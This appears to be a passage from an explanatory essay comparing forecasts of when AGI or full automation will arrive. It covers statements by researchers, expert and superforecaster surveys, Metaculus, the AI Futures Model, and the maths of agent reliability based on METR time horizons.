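This led Patel to disagree with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic. They thought companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because data on each kind of task is fairly easy to collect. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear after such a stall. Models would do many of the subtasks reasonably well, but they could not work as employees without learning on the job.

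Patel then named two dates on which he would bet at even odds. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. Douglas and Bricken expected agents to do such work reliably by the end of 2026. Patel expected it to take longer because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could score its attempt, and because there is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. He also pointed out that even ideas that look simple in hindsight take time to get working. It took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

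His other date was 2032, for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough for somebody to find a way.

Like Karpathy, Patel gave evidence for his diagnosis but based his dates on how long earlier progress took. His probability distributions were also very wide. He thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it, and described his view of AGI as "this decade or bust". The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. He did not think the supply of chips, electricity or money could support this growth beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, so the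 chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall. If the dates to which he gave even odds turned out to be too early, he thought the world might still look fairly normal in the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Kokotajlo replied beneath the essay that their timelines were not very different. He roughly agreed about the taxes, but he gave an even chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028 rather than 2032, because he expected automated coders to speed up the research that would produce it.

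In December 2025, Patel restated his argument as a dilemma in an essay that a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The labs were paying an industry of suppliers to build environments where AI models could practice tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this work would soon be pointless if the AI models were about to learn on the job by themselves, and that if they were not, AGI was not imminent, because people don't need special training on every piece of software they might use.

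The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a company might sensibly pay for such training even if it expected to need it for only two years. It could sell the improved models in the meantime. Still, the spending shows that in 2025 the labs could not rely on models to learn these skills on their own.

Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because he thinks AI will automate AI research. But later in November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that missing learning abilities still make today's models less productive.

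### Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks the models' weakness is more fundamental than a missing feature. He told Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. A model that generalises badly can do extremely well on the kinds of problem it has practised and then make basic mistakes on slightly different ones, so its test scores overstate its ability in ordinary work.

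The interview's title describes a move from "the age of scaling" to "the age of research". If more computing power would fix the weakness, we could estimate the date from how fast companies build data centres, but nobody can predict when a fix will come if it needs a new idea. Sutskever therefore gave a very wide forecast of 5 to 20 years for a system that can learn as well as a person. The early end of that range, 2030, is close to what some lab leaders expect.

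Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called large language models a "dead end" in the autumn of 2025. He thinks an intelligent system should learn from its own experience of the world, as an animal does, rather than by imitating human-written text. In his view, building a mind like a squirrel's would be most of the work of building AGI.

Karpathy argues that evolution must give animals a great deal in advance, because a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how from experience. We cannot rerun evolution, but he sees pretraining on human text as a crude, practical way to give a model a similar head start.

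LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, also doubts that language models are the way to human-level AI. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a system has to learn to predict the consequences of actions before it can plan well.

Several eminent researchers reject short timelines, but their reasons partly conflict, so their authority can't simply be added up. Karpathy thinks today's methods are a sound foundation with many parts still to be added, while Sutton thinks the foundation is wrong. If Sutton were right, Karpathy's ten years would be too optimistic, but each further improvement in language models is stronger evidence against Sutton's view than against Karpathy's. They share the observation that models learn much less flexibly than people and animals, and this deserves more weight than any of their dates.

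### Erdil's forecast in November 2026

Most of these arguments date from 2025, before the fastest progress. The forecast by Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is especially useful because he made it in late November 2026, when he could take that year's evidence into account. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, 14 years after the forecast. Erdil used to argue that it would take several decades, but his 2040 median is still far later than most lab leaders expect AI to match top experts.

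Erdil thinks his main disagreement with people like Kokotajlo is about a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI finds ways to use these resources more efficiently, which produces better AI, and the cycle continues until the world has had perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the cycle would last that long. He gives such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years.

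Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027 at slightly over 50%. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

The evidence that moved many forecasters in the autumn of 2026 was about how much AI speeds up AI research, so it bears more directly on the first of Kokotajlo's claims than on the second, as Karthik Tadepalli points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Many people with long timelines accept that AI could automate AI research, but think it would still need data from other fields to become an expert in them, and that this data takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible, though he says he hasn't studied it closely.

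Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation may suggest that he expects the next few years to be calmer than he does. If we take the upper figure, a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and assume that an explosion would soon lead to full automation, the probability rises by nearly 7 percentage points a year. Reaching 50% in 2040 then requires only another 30 points over the following eleven years, or less than 3 a year. On these figures, the risk per year is highest in the next three years, even though full automation will probably come later. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

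He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way. A forecast that gives a 20% chance of AI outperforming every human expert before 2029 is long only compared with other forecasts in this debate.

In December 2026, the dated forecasts and their authors' latest known views were as follows:

| Person | Milestone | Date named | When said | Main reason | Latest known view |
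|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | An agent people would hire like an employee or intern | About 2035 | October 2025 | Several abilities are missing and each is hard to supply | No new date; thinks much better of agents since December 2025 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 (even odds) | June 2025 | Little data on computer use, and long attempts before any score | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
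| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 (even odds) | June 2025 | No obvious way for models to keep learning | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
| Ilya Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 | Models generalise much worse than people | As in November 2025 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | November 2026 | Too little evidence for a software-only intelligence explosion | As in November 2026 |

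## What surveys and forecasting groups estimate

Lab leaders and prominent sceptics are an unusual sample because people become well known in this debate partly by holding strong views. Surveys can cover thousands of researchers. Forecasting sites and teams combine the guesses of people who make predictions regularly, and a few groups have built explicit models that extend measured trends. In 2026 these methods gave dates from 2027 to about 2050, with the latest dates coming from surveys.

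### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median answers were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is very hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. Some respondents may have thought of priests or judges, whom people might always want to be human, but the question was whether machines could do the work, not whether people would let them. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents were given a year and asked for a probability or the reverse,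 as the AI Futures Project points out. The group suspects that most experts haven't thought much about AGI forecasting. The survey is therefore better evidence of how unsure researchers were in 2023 than of when AI will reach either milestone.

AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers again in December 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) highlights the researchers' forecast for mathematics. The median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of seven, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast.

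The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a newer survey that questions the same computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced this survey, known as LEAP, which also includes members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That forecast now looks too cautious, but it was much better than the earlier estimate of 2054.

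LEAP asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

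These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at only 80%. Allowing for the other 20% pushes the date for an overall 50% chance later still, to about 2057, when the experts' distribution reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). By the same arithmetic, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Both figures are rough, because the medians for separate questions may come from different people.

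The wording of LEAP's question probably also makes the forecast somewhat later. It asked when more than half of LEAP's own panel would agree that AGI exists, and experts might take years to agree on that.

In the same survey, LEAP also asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver grades technologies by their effect on society. They gave a 35% chance, on average, that AI would reach one of the top two levels, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. So they thought an enormous effect by 2040 was considerably more likely than AGI under the strict definition. The 35% is arguably the more relevant number for people who mainly care about transformative AI.

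LEAP's experts gave these views before the fastest progress of 2026 and may have changed their minds since. The panel's next two surveys covered AI's dangers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and then its benefits. But the experts don't seem to change their views quickly. Their average rating on the Richter scale rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

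### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. Its question about AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, forecasters in February 2026 gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median forecast was once 50 years away.

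One of Metaculus's four conditions is a robotics task in which the system, given suitable hardware, must be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. An AI that could replace every office worker but couldn't assemble the car would not count. In other respects, the conditions are much easier to meet than LEAP's, because they don't require the system to outperform strong professionals in every office job.

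This may explain some of the 14-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP's superforecasters, and self-selection probably explains some of the rest. People choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to return to the question. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its superforecasters for their record on other subjects, so they are less likely to be AI enthusiasts, but many of them will also have followed AI less closely.

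More recently, Sentinel, a small team of forecasters who watch for large-scale catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November. A small team can revise its forecast within days of important news, whereas an average of 2,000 forecasts changes only as people update them. But Sentinel's date also depends on the judgement of very few people.

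### How a model turns a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The original version starts from METR's time horizon and asks when it will be long enough for AI to replace all of a company's coders, the milestone called Automated Coder. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

wait = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

where *h* is the horizon today, *H* is the horizon that would be enough, and *d* is the doubling time.

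Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates show how much the forecast date depends on the assumptions. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo had previously assumed that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, and that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. That requires 12 doublings and gives a date in late 2031. That April he changed the requirement to one working year and the doubling time to four months, which leaves 10.4 doublings and gives a date in late 2029. Both changes were reasonable, but he based the first on his judgement of how impressive a new model was, because nobody has measured how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

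In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason to think the requirement could be much lower. She points out that a one-hour task is very hard to divide among several people, but that large projects usually consist of many smaller ones. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might be able to divide a project of any size among other agents. In the formula, a requirement of 80 hours moves the date to spring 2028. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

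The full model also lets progress slow if growth in computing power or staff slows, and accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. It usually assumes that each doubling is easier than the one before, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. When Kokotajlo replaced this assumption with steady doubling in December 2025 and kept his other estimates fixed, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

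There is a good theoretical argument that doubling times should shorten, but it doesn't establish when. Fithian found that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is harder for AI than the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, which suggests that doubling times had not begun to shorten over that range.

In the model, AI that does all the coding becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher once its research taste matches that of the best human researchers. The model estimates how long this will take from how quickly AI has gone from the bottom to the top of the human range in other skills. It then converts ability at AI research into ability at everything else to get a date for TED-AI, a step the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. People with longer timelines especially doubt this conversion.

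The model does not separately account for a shortage of data or for missing abilities such as lasting memory, so its users have to adjust for these themselves. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030, the model's output, to mid-2032, partly because of possible data shortages and partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. Kokotajlo thought that continual learning and efficient use of data were the two most plausible limitations of current methods, but he kept his median unchanged because he thought AI could speed up research dramatically without either.

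Simpler extrapolations also gave dates well before LEAP's. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, most of what the world economy produces. The group admits that the calculation is silly in one sense, because every other fast-growing industry has eventually slowed down.

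An older approach was to estimate how much computing power the human brain uses and when AI developers would have as much. Cotra used a version of this in 2020 and got a median of 2050 for transformative AI. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With up-to-date figures, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

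### Why the AI Futures Project kept changing its dates

In December 2025 the group's dates became later. Its previous model, with every setting at its median, predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored the fact that research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and it contained a bug that exaggerated the effect.
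- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from recognising that experiments need computing power as well as researchers.
- One year came from other estimates, including about seven months because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Most of this revision came from correcting mistakes in a model. Slower AI progress accounted for only seven months of it, so the revision is weak evidence that AI disappointed in 2025.

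Kokotajlo did think, though, that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He believed that time horizons had been growing unusually fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep increasing it at that rate.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. This time they moved mainly because of new measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's improved set of tasks, on which the trend was faster, and strong results from three new models. It also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

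The forecasts then hardly moved for several months. By August, Kokotajlo had lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. His median for an SAR was around the end of 2028.

The forecasts changed sharply in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

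They got to 2027 in several ways. The AI Futures Model normally runs thousands of simulations, each with different settings. The group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, and in these the median date for an SAR was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well gave later dates, because it ruled out many of those in which the speed-up grew fastest. The simpler methods mostly gave later dates too:

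| What the group extended | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share a lot of evidence, much of it about one company, and a mistake about Anthropic would affect several of them at once. The filtered simulations are especially fragile, because they keep the runs to which the model had given a very low probability and base everything that follows on them. The group could not settle why the model had been wrong. But the last method, which assumes no further speed-up from automation, still gives mid-2028, although staff may exaggerate their gains. Someone who rejects the February date would need further reasons to return to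 a forecast in the 2030s.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He also complained that forecasters should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying how fast their research was going. His complaint is fair, because forecasters whose estimates move this much in three months were probably not making full use of the earlier evidence.

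### How good the forecasts have been

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, but her forecast was out of date within weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

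In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and this model had covered 1.3 of them with ten months left in the year. In March Cotra wrote that she now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra's forecast therefore seems to have been too low, even though METR could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours as of May.

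LEAP made a similar mistake at about the same time. Its median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd, who is a member of LEAP, compared many such predictions with what had happened by October 2026. He had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel had forecast a lower score, but models reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had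 also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts may not hold generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

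Forecasters have also been too optimistic about AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached only about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but much less than those arguments suggested. Many forecasters then had to guess whether the faster trend would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the old one, and the fast trend turned out to be right.

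AI progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

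Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue. Todd and other forecasters who expected little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026 have been right so far. The record is a good reason to distrust long timelines that assume test scores will improve slowly, but a much weaker reason to distrust those that depend on abilities the tests don't measure, which are what concern Karpathy and Sutskever.

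### Comparing the dates

The table groups the main forecasts by milestone, with the date on which each person or group made them.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | OpenAI | March 2028 (a goal) | Reaffirmed in 2026 |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
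| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| "Powerful AI" | Dario Amodei | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling continues to work | June 2026 |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel, reported by Croxton | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| All human cognitive abilities | Demis Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade | January 2026 |
| AGI, including some robotics | Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | 2033 (median) | February 2026 |
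| AGI, in all non-physical occupations | LEAP experts, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | April–May 2026 |
| An agent people would hire | Andrej Karpathy | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| AI that learns as well as a person | Ilya Sutskever | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 |
| Full automation | Ege Erdil | 2040 (median) | November 2026 |
| Every task | AI Impacts survey | 2047 (median) | 2023 |
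| Every occupation | AI Impacts survey | 2116 (median) | 2023 |

Several of these dates can't be compared directly. OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may set optimistically to motivate its staff. Amodei's and Lifland's dates depend on conditions that may not hold, especially now that some of the labs are calling for limits on their own progress. Karpathy's date is for a much easier milestone than the labs' dates are.

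The choice of milestone also matters more for some forecasters than for others. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to build better AI so quickly that TED-AI would follow soon after. Someone who doubts this could consistently expect an SAR in 2028 and full automation decades later.

Lifland's group and LEAP's experts do disagree, however. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat strong professionals on most tasks, though it also has to be affordable and on sale. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap may narrow when LEAP surveys its experts again.

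Erdil is one of the best-known advocates of long timelines, but he expects full automation ten years before the median expert in LEAP, the largest current survey, expects AGI. Full automation also requires more than AGI as LEAP defines it, because it includes physical work.

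## How long it takes to make agents reliable

Karpathy takes much of his intuition about AI timelines from his work on self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014 an early Waymo car drove Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he told Patel that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done". He expects agents to have the same gap between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product, at least in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

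### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow process of making a system reliable a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He found that each nine took about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years (he wasn't sure which).

That is 20 to 30 months per nine, so the failure rate halved every six to nine months. Patel put the human standard at one mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. If an early self-driving car makes a serious mistake every ten miles, it has to become 40,000 times more reliable, or gain 4.6 nines, to match a person. Even at Tesla's fast pace, this takes roughly 8 to 12 years.

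We can use the march of nines to predict a date only if we know how many nines a job needs and how long each one takes to reach. Both numbers could be very different for agents.

According to Patel, thousands of cars were already driving themselves in October 2025. Karpathy replied that this was still very few, that the cars were not yet economical, and that remote staff helped them more than passengers might expect, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. He will consider the job finished when people no longer need a driving licence. That is a very demanding standard, and some of the remaining work is to lower costs rather than to make the cars drive better.

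Patel also doubted the comparison with self-driving cars. Their developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down the road. Language models already have a good deal of both, so moving an agent into a new profession might be more like moving a working car to a new city. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thought the models still had many gaps and that software engineering covers a much wider range of situations than driving. He also thought mistakes in serious software matter more than people assume, since one careless change can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

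### How small errors add up

Long tasks need more reliability than short ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = *p*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time, and it needs about 99.99% per step to complete the task 99% of the time.

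The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested how well the formula describes real agents, using more than 10,000 attempts by nine AI models at artificial tasks of adjustable length. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, looking up each link before it could see the next. Seven of the models always succeeded on chains of two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on chains of sixteen.

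Mittal fitted three shapes of curve to the results, and *p*^*n* fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But on the chain task, some success rates dropped more abruptly than *p*^*n* predicts. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with sixteen. A constant error rate that gave 13% at sixteen links would give only 36% at eight, so this model must have made mistakes more often as the chain went on. Across Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after their first error.

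These models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, were all weak by the standards of late 2026. The experiment is decent evidence that errors compound, but it doesn't show how quickly today's best agents fail. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks also don't follow from the paper's own formula. With an average reliability of 0.61 per step, an agent would complete eight steps about 2% of the time, not 42%.

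### From a time horizon to a success rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model for METR's time horizons. It measures a task by the time a person needs, rather than by the number of steps, and assumes that the agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of that time. The derivation is short:

1. If the agent fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of getting through a task of length *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*).
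2. At the 50% time horizon *T*, this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 / *T*.
3. Substituting this into the first expression gives P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

An agent therefore succeeds at rate *q* on tasks of length *T* × log₂(1/*q*). That length is about 0.32*T* for an 80% success rate and 0.0145*T* for 99%. With its 50% horizon of about 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. That would explain how an agent can do some very impressive work and still be frustrating to work with.

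The formula also gives how long it takes to add each nine of reliability. When failures are rare, the failure rate on a given task is about 0.69*t*/*T*, so cutting it tenfold requires a time horizon ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

Karpathy's march of nines and METR's exponential trend are therefore compatible, because failures fall exponentially if each nine takes the same time. Tesla's 20 to 30 months per nine is close to the 23 months that follow from METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. Even at that pace, ten years is enough for about five more nines. Someone who uses the march of nines to argue for longer timelines still needs a reason to think that agents have very many nines to go, or that the trend will slow down.

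Recent doubling times have been much shorter than seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The figure since 2024 was 109 days before METR changed its set of tasks, so some of the apparent speed depends on the choice of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's figure.

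*METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to the new estimates, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Under the constant-rate formula, this means one more nine of reliability every year instead of every two years. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Growth had not slowed by 20 November 2026, when METR published its update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

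### How well the constant-rate formula fits

The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but the real ratio is smaller. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of 0.07. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, from which the formula would put its 50% horizon at just under ten hours. But METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours on the day it published this model's results, which suggests that its 50% horizon was higher than the formula predicts.

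METR's logistic curve can match these ratios, because its slope is adjustable. The two curves give very different answers at high success rates. Here they are for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with the slope of the logistic curve set to match GPT-5's ratio:

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
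| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2½ minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 9 seconds |

On the logistic curve, each nine takes 4.1 doublings rather than 3.3. That is 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 29 months if it doubles every seven. The last two rows are guesses on either curve, because METR has never measured a 99% horizon. METR expects that horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

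The constant-rate formula probably fails because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. GPT-5 was inconsistent on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it had the same chance of failing in every minute of every task, it would have been inconsistent on nearly all of them.

Older results show the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o handled customer-service tasks for a shop. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of the tasks eight times out of eight. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have done so on only about 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

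Fithian finds that METR's tasks seem to get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, which also conflicts with a constant rate of failure per minute. If the rate were constant, an agent would fail up to fifteen times as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones.

This supports Karpathy's description of the work, though not necessarily his dates. He said that once people use a product in the real world, it runs into "different pockets of behavior that need patching". If failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, developers make an agent more reliable by finding and fixing those failures, and each fix helps less as the tasks where the agent still fails become rarer. But concentrated failures also mean that an agent can be dependable at part of a job long before it can do the whole job.

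### When agents might reach 99%

We can use both curves to estimate when an agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person a full day. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. We assume that the work week in Faisal's report refers to METR's usual 50% standard.

| Curve | Doubling time | 99% on eight-hour tasks | 99.9% on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
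| Constant failure rate | 3.6 months | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Constant failure rate | 7 months | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Logistic | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Logistic | 7 months | Spring 2030 | 2032 |

These dates are rough because METR's measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others take. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its statistical method in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, some by up to 20%. The correction affected older models less, because results depend more on the choice of statistical method when agents can do nearly every task in the set.

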